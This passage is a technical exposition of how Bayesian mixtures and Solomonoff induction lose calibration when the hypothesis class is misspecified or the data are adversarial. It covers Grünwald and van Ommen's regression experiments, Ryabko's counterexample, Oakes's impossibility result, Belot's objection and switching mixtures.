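*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) uses a similar pair of hypotheses, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Each flip moves the log-odds by two bits instead of one, and the forecasts swing between about 20% and 80%. Because these hypotheses are more extreme, the extra loss on a fair coin rises to 0.32 bits per flip.

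### A nearest hypothesis

Now suppose that the coin is slightly loaded, so that heads has probability 0.6, and keep the hypotheses "1/3" and "2/3". The lead of heads over tails grows by 0.2 per flip on average, reaching about 200 after 1,000 flips. By then the weights have settled on "2/3" for good, and the forecasts have settled at 67%, but heads come up only 60% of the time.

To see why "2/3" wins, we can calculate each hypothesis's relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the expected extra log loss per step from using the hypothesis instead of the true probabilities. For this coin it is

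0.6 log₂(0.6 / (2/3)) + 0.4 log₂(0.4 / (1/3)) = 0.014 bits for "2/3"

and, by the same calculation, 0.214 bits for "1/3". The difference of 0.2 bits is exactly the rate at which the log-odds grow.

The statistician Robert Berk proved a general theorem of this kind in 1966. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) applies it in this form: with probability one, the weight of any open set containing all the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy approaches 1. With the fair coin, "1/3" and "2/3" both have a relative entropy of 0.085 bits. The theorem then implies only that their joint weight approaches 1, but it is already 1 at the start. The theorem doesn't rule out the weight swinging between them forever.

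Berk's result needs conditions on the class. Kleijn and van der Vaart extended it to infinite-dimensional classes in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), under further assumptions. Some such assumptions are necessary. Two examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) show that it is not enough for the prior to put weight arbitrarily close to the nearest hypothesis.

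Even where the theorem applies, the nearest hypothesis can be far from the truth. If heads has probability 0.51, the nearest hypothesis is still "2/3", and in the long run only 51% of the forecasts made at 67% come true. The forecasts also take longer to settle near 67%. After 10,000 flips of this coin, heads leads tails by 200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 100, so there is still a small chance that "1/3" is ahead.

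Grünwald and van Ommen compare these waiting times for their hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8. After 50 flips of a coin with a true probability of 0.6, the chance that heads do not outnumber tails is about 10%. If the true probability were 0.8, matching one of the hypotheses, the chance would be less than 1 in 10,000. When the true probability is not in the class, it therefore takes longer to identify even the best hypothesis in the class. This delay is harmless with two hypotheses, but a large class has many more bad hypotheses that could outperform the best one by luck.

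### Laplace's rule on doubling runs

We can repair the coin examples by including every possible bias. If we spread the prior weight evenly over all biases from 0 to 1, the mixture follows Laplace's rule: after *k* heads in *n* flips, it gives heads a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This works for any coin with a fixed bias.

Laplace's rule fails on a sequence whose frequencies never settle. Suppose the data are 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. At the end of a run, about two-thirds of all flips so far match that run, so the rule gives that outcome a probability of about 2/3 on the next flip. But every flip in the next run has the opposite outcome.

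For example, by the end of the run of 512 tails, the sequence contains 682 tails and 341 heads. The forecast probability of another tail is 683/1025, or 67%, but the next 1,024 flips are all heads. During this run, the forecast probability of heads rises from 33% to 67%, passing 50% about a third of the way through. The next 2,048 flips are all tails.

To check calibration, we can count the flips on which the forecast of heads was between 45% and 55%:

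| Run | Such forecasts during the run | Share of heads after all such forecasts so far |
|---|---|---|
| 256 heads | 70 | 66% |
| 512 tails | 139 | 33% |
| 1,024 heads | 276 | 66% |
| 2,048 tails | 552 | 33% |
| 4,096 heads | 1,103 | 67% |

A calibrated forecaster would have a share near 50% in every row. Here the share keeps swinging between about one-third and two-thirds, because each run contains about as many of these forecasts as all the earlier runs together.

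*Radical Probabilism* has a version with runs of 5, 25, 125 and so on. With these longer runs, Laplace's rule gives a probability of about 5/6 to the outcome whose run is about to end.

Berk's theorem does not help, because the data have no nearest constant bias. The bias that best describes the flips so far keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3. A slightly weaker form of the regret bound still holds. The rule's total loss exceeds that of the best constant bias by at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits, or 12 bits after 4,095 flips. The total loss doesn't look alarming either, because at the end of each run it averages about 0.92 bits per flip, less than the 1 bit per flip that a constant forecast of 50% would lose.

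The class of constant biases is also wrong about the alternating sequence 010101…, since no constant bias produces strict alternation. But the frequency of 1s quickly settles at 1/2, and the class contains that bias. After 999 bits, Laplace's rule assigns a probability of 500/1001 to a 1, and its later forecasts stay even closer to 50%. These forecasts are calibrated over all steps together, but not over the steps after a 0, where the next bit is always 1. A class can therefore be large enough for one selection rule and too small for another.

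A short program can print either sequence. A search that included that program would eventually predict the doubling runs almost perfectly, because it would learn when the next change was due. The failure comes from the small class of programs, not from inherently unpredictable data.

### Regression with too many easy points

The nearest hypothesis in the coin examples was badly calibrated. Grünwald and van Ommen designed experiments in which the nearest hypothesis is excellent, to test whether Bayesian inference would find it.

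The task is to predict a number *Y* from up to 50 input variables. The class contains a linear model for each number of inputs from 0 to 50. In each model, *Y* is a weighted sum of the model's inputs plus normally distributed noise with the same variance everywhere. Grünwald and van Ommen used standard priors for the coefficients and the variance, and a prior over the models that gives more weight to those with few inputs.

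In the experiment with a correct class, *Y* was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with a variance of 1/40. The other 46 inputs had no effect on *Y*. In the experiment with a wrong class, a fair coin toss for each data point decided whether all the inputs and *Y* were exactly zero or the data were as before, but with a noise variance of 1/20.

The noise variance now depends on the inputs, so no model in the class fits. But the nearest model is the same in both experiments. It uses the first four inputs with coefficients of 0.1 and has a noise variance of 1/40, which is the correct average over both types of point. Its predictions of *Y* are the best possible, and their average squared error equals its noise variance. The points at zero lie exactly where this model predicts, so one would expect them to help.

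Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs. With the correct model class, Bayesian inference performed excellently on every measure. With the wrong class, it gave most of the weight to models with many useless inputs. For about the first hundred observations, its average squared error was about three times that of the nearest model in the class. It was also overconfident, because its actual squared errors were larger than it predicted.

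Adding 50 more useless inputs made the recovery take much longer when the class was wrong, but made almost no difference when it was correct. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect, but do not prove, that with unlimited inputs the method would never recover. Grünwald and John Langford proved in 2007 that this kind of failure can be permanent in a more artificial classification problem.

The result is puzzling because the regret bound still applies. The mixture's total log loss cannot be much higher than that of the nearest model, and any single model with a log loss that low would also have a low squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen's explanation is that a mixture's predictions can be quite unlike those of any model in it.

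In this case the best forecast is very narrow when all the inputs are zero and wide otherwise. Each model in the class has only one forecast width, but a mixture of models with different coefficients on the useless inputs can have both. When all the inputs are zero, these coefficients have no effect, so the models make the same prediction and the mixture's forecast is narrow. When the inputs are not zero, the predictions differ and the forecast is wide. Spreading weight over different values of coefficients that should be zero therefore lets the mixture approximate the true pattern of noise and lowers its log loss, but the useless inputs then distort its predictions of *Y*.

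Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" if the mixture can stay far from every member of the class in this way. Bad misspecification cannot happen if the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members' probabilities. For this regression problem, a convex class would have to allow noise that follows any mixture of normal distributions, which they consider impractical.

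The failure persisted under many changes to the set-up. It appeared even with a single model that used all 50 inputs, though in that case the method slowly recovered. When the easy points varied slightly around zero, the effect was smaller but still present. One standard prior for the coefficients worked well until the share of easy points increased. Common alternatives to Bayesian model selection, including several forms of cross-validation, also had serious problems with these data. By contrast, a version of Bayes' rule that gives each observation less influence did well.

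Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose data that would cause the problem, and that how often real data cause it still needs to be studied. Their experiments are therefore only weak evidence about how common the problem is, but they strongly support the claim that having one reliable hypothesis in the class is not enough, even when it is the nearest to the truth and has a reasonable prior weight.

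### A class that no mixture can combine

In all of these examples, the mixture's log loss stays close to that of its best hypothesis. Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, proved that this fails for some classes. With any prior over such a class, the mixture's regret grows in proportion to the number of steps on some data. Yet there is a predictor, not a mixture of the class, whose average regret per step goes to zero on all data.

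Ryabko constructs the class using data with three symbols, 0, 1 and 2. A loaded coin gives a 1 with probability 1/3 and a 0 with probability 2/3. The class has one expert for each infinite sequence that is typical of this coin, and in all these sequences the frequency of 1s approaches 1/3. Each expert forecasts with the coin's probabilities as long as the data follow its sequence. After the first difference, it forecasts a 2 with certainty forever.

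If the data follow one of these sequences, the expert for that sequence loses an average of 0.918 bits per step, the same as a predictor that uses the loaded coin's probabilities. We can match every expert by using those probabilities directly and reserving some weight for data that turn into endless 2s. This predictor's average regret goes to zero.

A Bayesian mixture of the experts does much worse. Up to a small correction, the probability that it gives to the data is a product of two factors:

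- the probability that the loaded coin gives to the data
- the total prior weight of the experts whose sequences begin with the data

The loaded coin has about 2^(0.918*n*) typical strings of length *n*, and the prior must divide its weight among them. For a typical string, the second factor is therefore at most about 2^(−0.918*n*), the same size as the first. The mixture loses about 1.84 bits per step, twice as much as the best expert. Assigning probability 1/3 to each of the three symbols would lose only 1.58 bits per step.

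The mixture's stated probabilities are just as bad. Suppose we divide the prior weight among the experts according to the loaded coin's probabilities. When a 1 arrives, experts that had a 0 in that place hold two-thirds of the remaining weight, and they now forecast a 2. When a 0 arrives, experts that had a 1 in that place hold one-third of the remaining weight, and they also forecast a 2. The mixture therefore gives a 2 a probability of 67% after every 1 and 33% after every 0, even though a 2 never comes.

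This theorem requires an uncountable class, one with too many members to number one after another. Because prior weights sum to one, only countably many members of a class can have positive weight. If the class is countable, every member can have positive weight, so the regret bound applies. Programs are finite strings, so we can number them, and the theorem therefore does not apply to M or to a search over finitely many programs.

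A predictor can do well against many uncountable classes. Laplace's rule does well against all constant biases because nearby biases give similar forecasts, so the weight of a small neighbourhood can replace the weight of a single bias. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, proves a similar result for all sources whose probabilities depend on a limited number of past symbols. In the counterexample, two experts with nearly the same sequence give opposite advice as soon as their sequences differ, so the weight of an expert's neighbours cannot replace its own.

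Ryabko argues that other methods of combining experts also fail on this class, because each expert already gives the data so little probability that any further reduction from a prior weight is too much.

Ryabko (2016) proved in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* that if the source does belong to the class, some Bayesian mixture achieves the lowest worst-case average loss that any predictor can achieve in the long run, however large the class is. He concludes that one should enlarge a class until it includes the source, even if the larger class makes perfect prediction impossible. For instance, if we can model large movements of a price but not small ones, we should allow the small ones to be arbitrary. He acknowledges that this can make the modelling harder. It also requires us to know which aspects of the source we cannot model, and someone who knew that about the fair coin would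 not have chosen "1/3" and "2/3".

### Which misfits harm calibration

Adding the hypothesis "fair" is enough to fix the predictor for the fair coin. With a prior weight of only 1%, this hypothesis starts 6.6 bits behind the other two together, but it gains almost 0.085 bits per flip. After 1,000 flips it is typically about 65 bits ahead, and nearly all later forecasts are very close to 50%.

The same reasoning applies to other classes. Suppose a predictor often forecasts a probability near *p*, but the predicted event occurs with frequency *q* on those steps. A second forecaster that copied the predictor but used *q* on those steps would have a lower log loss there. The average difference per step would be the relative entropy between *q* and *p*, which is 0.085 bits for frequencies of 1/2 and forecasts of 2/3. If the class contained this forecaster, or another that did as well, the total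 difference would eventually exceed the limit on regret. The error can therefore continue on a fixed share of the steps only if the class contains no such forecaster.

A class can therefore be wrong about the source without harming calibration, as long as it can match the frequencies we check. For the alternating sequence, the constant biases can match the frequency over all steps, but not over only the steps after a 0. A small class usually cannot match the frequencies we check, because the corrected forecaster has to reproduce the whole mixture and then adjust it, which makes it more complicated than any hypothesis in the mixture.

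If the class harms calibration, we may still be able to correct its forecasts from outside. When the true probability is 0.6, a record keeper can learn to read "67%" as "60%". This works even for the fair coin, although the weights oscillate forever, because heads follow half of the forecasts at every level and we can read them all as 50%. No fixed correction works for Laplace's rule on the doubling runs, because heads have followed two-thirds of the forecasts near 50% by the end of a long run of heads, but only one-third by the end of the next run.

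## Calibration of the full search on data no program generates

A small class can lose calibration because it leaves out the forecaster that would correct its errors. The full search contains every computable predictor, but its forecasts can still lose calibration on some data. Some of these failures are too fine for any program to detect. In this section, M means the normalized version, whose two forecasts add up to one, except where the text says "plain M".

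### How finely to check

Calibration "at about 80%" doesn't specify how close the observed frequency must be to the forecast. One version of the test uses fixed bins, such as ten bins each ten percentage points wide, and requires the frequency in each bin to end up inside the bin. A forecaster who says 71% for events that happen 79% of the time passes this test. A stricter version requires this for every bin, however narrow, so a forecaster with a lasting error of any size fails. In both versions the bin edges matter, because nearly equal forecasts, such as 79.9% and 80.1%, can fall in different bins.

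The third version selects steps with a rule that a program can carry out, such as "every second step" or "every step after three 1s in a row". For a predictor we can run, a program can also carry out the rule "every step with a forecast between 70% and 80%". No program can do this for M, because no program can compute M's forecasts. Sorting the steps by M's forecasts is therefore a different test from sorting them with computable rules, and M can pass one and fail the other.

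All three versions are about the long run, so they apply only to bins and rules that pick out infinitely many steps.

### The corrected copy

Suppose M gives a 1 a probability of 80% on a large set of steps, but only 70% of those steps produce a 1. A corrected copy of M that forecast 70% on those steps and agreed with M everywhere else would lose about 0.041 bits less than M per corrected step, on average. If the copy were a program of 200 bits, M's regret relative to it could never exceed 200 bits, so the error would have to end after about 4,900 such steps. Ebtekar and colleagues stress that the bound holds even if an adversary chooses the data. If every such error could be corrected by a program, M would seem to be calibrated on every sequence.

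The argument fails because the copy has to calculate M's forecasts to know when to correct them. Plain M, before normalization, belongs to its own hypothesis class, as Sterkenburg notes, because a program can approach its probabilities from below. A corrected copy of either plain or normalized M might not belong to that class, because estimates of the forecasts can rise and fall, as they did in the toy class. Suppose the copy has assigned some probability to a string because the estimate was inside the bin. If the estimate later leaves the bin, the copy would have to take that probability back, but an approximation from below can only rise.

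Part of the argument still holds if some program tracks M's forecasts on the data with an error that shrinks to zero, and if the forecasts stay away from 0% and 100%. We can then compare M with a corrected version of that program, and the regret bound rules out a lasting calibration error on any fixed share of the steps, except for forecasts very close to the edge of a bin. Larger failures require data on which no program can track M's forecasts.

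### A sequence built against M

Putnam's construction also works against M, although no program can carry it out. Each next bit is the one to which M assigns less probability, or 0 if there is a tie.

M never assigns more than 50% to the bit that occurs, so it loses at least 1 bit per step. The program that copies coin tosses loses exactly 1 bit per step. If this program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, M's total loss after *n* steps is between *n* and *n* + 10 bits. M's losses beyond 1 bit per step therefore total at most 10 bits, however long the sequence runs. M loses an extra 0.029 bits when it assigns 49% instead of 50% to the bit that occurs, so it can be off by a percentage point or more on at most 343 steps, and its forecasts converge to 50%.

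In the toy class, M gives 0 a probability of 72% at the first step, so the first bit is a 1, which eliminates every program except the copying one. M loses 1.82 bits on that step. Every later step is a tie, so the remaining bits are all 0s, and M keeps forecasting 50% because no toy program describes this pattern. In the full search, the program "1 and then 0s" would gain weight and M would soon give 0 a probability above 50%, so the next bit would be a 1. The sequence therefore eventually breaks every pattern that a program can describe.

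The sequence is therefore random in Martin-Löf's sense. Levin's definition allows M's total loss to be lower than the coin's by up to some fixed number of bits, and here it is never lower. Now suppose a computable rule selected steps on which 60% of the bits were 1s. A program could forecast 60% on those steps and 50% on the others, which would save 0.029 bits per selected step. If the program had 100 bits, then after about 3,500 selected steps the regret bound would force M's total loss below 1 bit per step, which never happens. So if a computable rule selects infinitely many steps, 1s appear on half of them, which matches M's forecasts of nearly 50%.

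Sorting the steps by M's own forecasts gives a different picture. In the long run, the record looks like this:

| Forecast of a 1 | Share of all steps | Frequency of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 45% to 55% | 100% | 50% |
| 45% to just under 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% to 55% | 50% | 0% |

M is calibrated if a single bin covers the forecasts around 50%. If two bins meet at 50%, the forecasts in each are off by about 50 percentage points, because the next bit is always the one M gives the lower probability, even when the difference is slight.

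A gambler who knew M's forecasts to enough decimal places could win every bet on this sequence, but no program can do this. A predictor we can run does worse, because the sequence built against it is computable. Even if the predictor's class includes the fair coin, so that its forecasts also converge to 50%, a program can pick out the steps on which the predictor gives 1 a probability above 50%, and on those steps the next bit is always 0.

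The same construction works for probabilities other than 50%. Suppose the next bit is 0 whenever M gives a 1 a probability of at least 79%, and 1 otherwise. A program for a coin that produces 1s 79% of the time gives every 0 a probability of 21% and every 1 a probability of 79%. M gives each 0 that occurs at most 21%, and each 1 that occurs less than 79%. M therefore loses at least as much as the coin's program on every step, but its total regret stays bounded, so its forecasts converge to 79%. The sequence is random for this coin, so 79% of its bits are 1s. But every 1 comes when the forecast is below 79%, so no forecast in the bin from 79% to 81% is followed by a 1.

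If we choose the bins in advance and a program can compute their edges, then for any universal machine, M is miscalibrated on some sequence. We can fix this by blurring the edges, so that a forecast near an edge counts partly in the bin on each side. Forecasts just above and just below 79% then mix, and the observed frequency matches the forecasts.

### A failure that blurred edges do not repair

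For some universal machines, M fails much more seriously. Hutter and Muchnik, who were studying convergence, built a random sequence on which M's forecasts do not converge to 50%. Their construction also has consequences for calibration.

The semimeasure ν covers only the sequences that come before their random sequence, the target, in dictionary order. When the target's next bit is a 0, ν therefore assigns a probability of 100% to a 0. When the next bit is a 1, ν covers all the continuations that start with a 0 and some of those that start with a 1, so it assigns a probability between 50% and 100% to a 0.

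Every forecast short of certainty favours the wrong bit. Let *r* be the share of all continuations, measured by the coin, that come before the target. When *r* is above 1/2, the next bit is a 1, but ν forecasts a 0 with probability 1/(2*r*), which is 83% for *r* = 0.6 and 63% for *r* = 0.8. Since the target is random, *r* spreads evenly between 0 and 1 in the long run, so the wrong forecasts spread over the whole range from 50% to 100%.

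Hutter and Muchnik's universal mixture puts 99% of its weight on ν, and the other 1% changes most forecasts only slightly. When the mixture assigns 0 a probability between 60% and 90%, the next bit is 0 at most about a quarter of the time. With 99.9% of the weight on ν, that share is at most about 3%. Blurring the edges of the bins doesn't help, because the bins are wide and the errors lie well inside them.

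The regret bound still holds. On the target, ν loses nothing on the 0s and an average of 2 bits on the 1s, or 1 bit per step overall, the same as the coin. A corrected copy of ν that predicted 0 whenever ν was certain and 1 otherwise would lose nothing. But that copy would print the target, which no program can do, so it is not among the predictors the bound compares M with.

This example requires a universal machine that assigns nearly all of its inputs to ν, and a sequence that a fair coin has no chance of producing. It shows that universality alone does not guarantee calibration, but not that a machine chosen for ordinary reasons would fail as badly. The mixture over only computable measures avoids this failure because it converges on every random sequence.

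### No forecaster is calibrated on every sequence

The general impossibility is older than these examples. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid proved that Bayesian forecasters expect to be calibrated. He saw that this creates a conflict, because forecasters who turn out to be badly calibrated cannot correct their later forecasts without departing from their own prior. A prior that was calibrated whatever happened would remove the conflict. Dawid doubted that one existed but did not rule it out.

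*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that no prior is calibrated on all data. For example, suppose each day's chance of rain depends on that day's forecast. If the forecast is 50% or less, the chance of rain is 50 percentage points higher than the forecast, so a forecast of 30% makes rain 80% likely. If the forecast is above 50%, the chance of rain is lower than the forecast. The forecast is therefore always wrong. By the law of large numbers, it rains in the long run on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast, whereas calibration requires 30%.

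The proof covers every fixed rule that turns the past into a probability, whether or not a program can compute it, so it covers M. Against nature's strategy, M loses at least 1 bit per step on average, but its regret relative to the fair coin stays bounded. Its forecasts therefore converge to 50%, as they do on the sequence built from its less likely bits. Oakes also assumes that the forecaster repeats exactly the same forecast infinitely often. M may never do that, which is why the examples above use bins.

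Dawid replied to Oakes with a paper whose title declared inductive inference impossible. A milder response is to require calibration only under tests that a program can carry out, and M passes those tests on the sequence built against it. Sterkenburg quotes a joke about nature and computability by the statistician Mark Schervish, who also replied to Oakes, and the joke applies to this response as well. Nature needs only to react to the forecasts, and there is no reason to assume that it must do so by a computable rule. When the forecaster is an actual machine that publishes its forecasts, an opponent with an ordinary computer can also react to them.

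Oakes's proof also assumes that each outcome can depend on the forecast made for it. The proof does not apply to a forecaster who chooses at random between nearby forecasts after the outcome has been fixed.

### Predictable bits among arbitrary ones

Most real data are neither fully predictable nor hostile. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, studied sequences with a pattern in only some of the bits. In their simplest example, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary:

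00 11 11 00 11 00 00 11 …

A child would soon predict the even bits. The practical motivation is classification. A fairly simple rule may map the image of a handwritten character to its label, but perhaps no program describes where the images come from.

M's regret relative to a program that forecasts 50% on the odd bits and copies on the even ones is bounded, but this doesn't guarantee that M forecasts the even bits well. Suppose the odd bits are the halting bits. Over the first million of them, M loses only about 50 bits, while the program loses a million. M is then almost a million bits ahead, and the bound would still hold if M lost that entire lead through bad forecasts of the even bits. To exclude this, we would need to compare M with a forecaster that matches it on the odd bits and copies on the even ones, but that forecaster would again have to compute M.

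Lattimore and colleagues therefore needed a different proof. Let *f* be a program that reads the past bits, either predicts the next bit or abstains, and always finishes. They prove that if *f* predicts infinitely often and is right every time it predicts, then M's probability for the correct bit on those steps approaches 100%, whatever the other bits are.

The proof bounds the total weight of the programs in the search that print the past correctly and then print the wrong bit on a step where *f* predicts. That bit is the program's first disagreement with *f*, so we can cut the output there, which makes the program a self-contained description of one finite string, the past followed by the wrong bit. Flipping the last bit of a string changes the total weight of its self-contained descriptions by at most a constant factor, so the wrong continuation has at most a constant times the weight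 of the self-contained descriptions of the correct one. By a theorem of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, the total weight of such descriptions is a vanishing share of M's probability along any infinite sequence, so the share of the wrong bit vanishes too.

The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. It also requires *f* to finish on every past, or at least every past that occurs. A predictor could get the 1s among the halting bits right by running each program until it halts, but on the 0s it would run forever. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that M can fail to learn from such a predictor, but they leave the question open.

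Plain M, without normalization, does not always learn even the repeated bits, because some of its probability leaks away to programs that stop. After some strings, nearly all of it leaks. To build such a string, we choose a number *n* and add bits one at a time. Whenever a lower bound shows that M gives one of the two extensions more than 2⁻ⁿ, we append the other bit. Each step uses up more than 2⁻ⁿ of M's probability, so the process ends, and both extensions of the final string then have probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. But *n* is enough to describe the final string, so the string's own probability is at least about 1/*n*². For *n* = 30, ignoring constants, M's forecasts for 0 and 1 as the next bit add up to about one in 600,000.

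Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together and write every bit twice. On the resulting sequence, the probability that plain M assigns to the repeated bit does not converge to 100%, for any universal machine. Normalization, which Solomonoff insisted on and most later researchers treated as a matter of taste, makes a real difference here.

### Garrabrant's two questions

The theorem on selected bits requires a pattern without noise. Scott Garrabrant asked about noisy cases in *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction*.

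The first question is whether M's forecasts converge with probability one to the bias of a coin when that bias is incomputable. Solomonoff's theorem implies that they do for almost every bias. Suppose someone draws the bias uniformly from 0 to 1 and then tosses the coin forever. The tosses then follow the measure behind Laplace's rule, which a program can compute. M's forecasts therefore converge with probability one to those of Laplace's rule, which converge to the bias. Any exceptional biases have total probability zero under the uniform draw. Since almost all biases are incomputable, the result holds for almost all incomputable biases.

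This leaves open the case of a particular bias chosen with M in mind. Even then, most of M's forecasts are good. If the program for Laplace's rule has 50 bits, M's expected loss over a million tosses is typically at most about 60 bits higher than that of a forecaster who knows the bias. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected number of tosses on which M is off by more than ten percentage points is then at most about 2,100.

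In Garrabrant's second, harder question, the odd bits come from a fair coin, and an adversary who can see all earlier bits chooses the even bits in an incomputable way. He asks whether M's forecasts on the odd bits converge to 50%. The regret bound again allows M to offset gains on one kind of bit with losses on the other. The proof by Lattimore and colleagues doesn't carry over, because a coin toss never contradicts a forecast of 50%, so no bit shows where to cut a program's output. They list the noisy version of their theorem as an open problem and expect it to need a new approach.

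A negative answer would count against M, because "every odd step" is about as simple as a selection rule can be. It would mean that an adversary's actions between fair tosses could make M's forecasts of those tosses wrong again and again. Nobody appears to have published an answer.

### Certain of its own success

M assigns probability zero to its own miscalibration, even though some sequences make it fail. In 2013 the philosopher Gordon Belot criticized Bayesian reasoning in general on similar grounds. *Pride and Probability* (Zaffora Blando, 2024) traces his criticism to a theorem by Paul Lévy, which applies to any hypothesis about an infinite sequence, such as "from some point on, all the bits are 0". By this theorem, Bayesian reasoners must assign probability one to reaching the truth, meaning that as more bits are observed, their probability for the hypothesis will approach 100% if it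 is true and 0% if it is false.

Belot considers reasoners for whom, whatever the data so far, some continuation would raise the probability of "all 0s from some point on" to at least 50% and another would lower it below 50%. M is such a reasoner, since a long run of 0s raises this probability and a long run of typical coin tosses lowers it. Alternating the two kinds of continuation produces a sequence on which the probability never settles.

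Belot argues that such sequences are typical, using a topological notion of size that does not depend on anyone's prior. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if, after any finite beginning, further data can rule it out. A set is topologically small if it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. Belot's reasoners succeed only on a small set in this sense, yet they are certain they will succeed.

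The objection also applies to M's calibration. After any finite string of bits, we can switch to the sequence built against M. That sequence adds enough 0s to the bin for forecasts of 50% to 55% to bring the frequency of 1s there below 10%, and this takes only finitely many bits. The sequences on which this happens infinitely often are therefore topologically typical, although M gives them a total probability of zero.

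How worrying this is depends on whether topological size is a good guide to what to expect. Zaffora Blando points out that the sequences in which the frequency of 1s approaches 1/2 also form a topologically small set. Someone who relied on topological size would therefore expect the frequencies in a long series of coin tosses never to settle. This is a strong reason not to read "typical" as "likely". But the objection to the reasoner's certainty does not depend on topology, because a probability of zero that comes from the prior is no evidence about data that the prior may describe badly.

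Some philosophers have answered Belot by changing the theory of probability. Brian Weatherson replaces single probabilities with ranges, and Adam Elga gives up the rule that lets us add infinitely many probabilities. Simon Huttegger tries to keep the standard rules. In 2015 he proposed treating two hypotheses as the same if no finite amount of data could distinguish them, which makes the troublesome questions empirically meaningless. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) takes the opposite approach, adding infinitely small and infinitely large numbers to the theory. Reasoners can then give a positive, not infinitely small, probability to their own failure on hypotheses beyond the reach of finite evidence, which is exactly where the modesty Belot asked for seems appropriate.

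Zaffora Blando stays within the standard theory and asks for which questions Belot's complaint holds. If finite data can approximate the answer closely enough, as with the number of 1s in the first hundred bits, then success is typical in both the topological and the probabilistic sense. Every sufficiently complex class of questions contains one for which success is typical in one sense but not the other. She also stresses that Lévy's theorem only describes what reasoners expect from their own point of view and does not guarantee that they will succeed.

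### What remains to be proved

Abram Demski has asked for such an outside guarantee. He wants proof that two specific properties hold for arbitrary sequences before he concludes that Solomonoff induction is free of these problems.

The first is convergence. On any sequence, the search's probabilities should settle down, both for the data and for the hidden bits behind them, meaning the program on the machine's input tape and the contents of its work tape. The second is calibration. Of all the forecasts between 79% and 81%, the share that come true should eventually enter that range and stay there, and the same should hold for every other range. Demski regards convergence to 50% on an adversarial sequence as a much weaker result.

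The demand for calibration cannot be met if taken literally. The sequence built against the edge at 79% makes M miscalibrated in exactly the range Demski mentions, and this holds for every universal machine. He allows for weaker versions of both properties, and blurring the edges of the ranges is a natural one, but Hutter and Muchnik's mixture is still miscalibrated with blurred edges.

That mixture also fails the demand for convergence. Along the target sequence, the weight of ν depends on *r*, the share of continuations that come before the target. Whenever *r* is above 1/2, which is half the time, ν has at least 98% of the weight. But *r* also comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and each time the weight of ν falls close to zero. The search's probability that ν produced the data therefore never converges. The weights of the two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin oscillated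 in the same way, but here the class contains every program.

It is unknown whether a better choice of machine avoids these failures. Saarinen reports that every universal mixture fails to converge on some random sequence, but the bad forecasts could be too rare to affect the frequencies. There appears to be no published proof that some universal machine makes M calibrated on every sequence once the edges are blurred, and no published counterexample that covers all machines. A proof would have to compare M with corrected copies of itself, and the regret bound does not cover that comparison.

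## Prediction methods that do not need a fitting hypothesis

Correcting a predictor's forecasts would often restore its calibration, but the regret bound guarantees this correction only if a hypothesis in the class already makes it. One response is to enlarge the class. Other methods adjust the weights less after each observation, choose forecasts that will pass calibration tests, or use hypotheses that describe only part of the data.

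### A hypothesis for "none of these"

A catch-all hypothesis reserves some prior weight, say 1%, for the possibility that all the other hypotheses are false. Bayes' rule cannot use it in this form, because updating a hypothesis's weight requires the probability that the hypothesis assigns to each new bit, and "none of these" does not assign one.

Someone therefore has to choose the catch-all's forecasts, and that choice determines which calibration failures it can fix. For example, the catch-all might always forecast 50% for heads, alongside two other hypotheses that always forecast 1/3 and 2/3. If the coin is fair, the catch-all soon gets almost all the weight because its forecast is correct. If heads has probability 0.6 instead, the catch-all loses an average of 0.029 bits per flip more than the true probabilities would, while the 2/3 hypothesis loses only 0.014 bits more. The catch-all's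 weight then shrinks towards zero, and heads still come up 60% of the time after forecasts of about 67%.

A better catch-all would learn from the data, as Laplace's rule does. With a prior weight of 1%, Laplace's rule typically overtakes "2/3" on this coin after about 700 flips, and the forecasts then approach 60%. But Laplace's rule fails on the doubling runs, and adding another catch-all that always forecasts 50% does not help there, because Laplace's rule is more than 300 bits ahead of it after 4,095 flips.

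A useful catch-all must therefore predict the data better than the hypotheses it replaces, which makes it an ordinary hypothesis. If we keep extending it to cover more patterns, we end up with something like M.

We could also drop the requirement that the catch-all's probabilities sum to one. If it gives 60% to a 0 and 60% to a 1, it loses 0.74 bits per step whichever bit comes next, and it overtakes any hypothesis that keeps losing more than that. This could serve as an alarm for someone who expects to predict nearly every bit. But the catch-all would also overtake the correct hypothesis about a fair coin, which loses 1 bit per flip.

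A more direct way to detect a poor fit is to test a particular assumption, such as independence. The first 31 flips of the doubling runs change between heads and tails only 4 times, whereas independent flips with the same number of heads would change 13 or 14 times on average. But independence has infinitely many testable consequences, and real data usually depart slightly from any simple model. With enough data and enough tests, almost every useful model will fail at least one, and we cannot tell from the failure what to forecast instead.

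### Mixtures that can switch

We can also enlarge a class by adding predictors that switch between its hypotheses over time. After each Bayesian update, a switching mixture moves a small share α of each hypothesis's weight to the others. With two hypotheses and α = 1%, weights of 99.9% and 0.1% become 98.9% and 1.1%. A hypothesis that has predicted badly for a million steps can then regain weight within a few steps if it starts predicting well.

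The regret bound now covers rivals that switch between hypotheses. With two hypotheses and α = 1%, each switch adds log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits to the bound, each step without a switch adds 0.0145 bits, and the choice of the first hypothesis adds 1 bit. Relative to a rival that switches ten times in 10,000 steps, the mixture's regret is at most about 212 bits.

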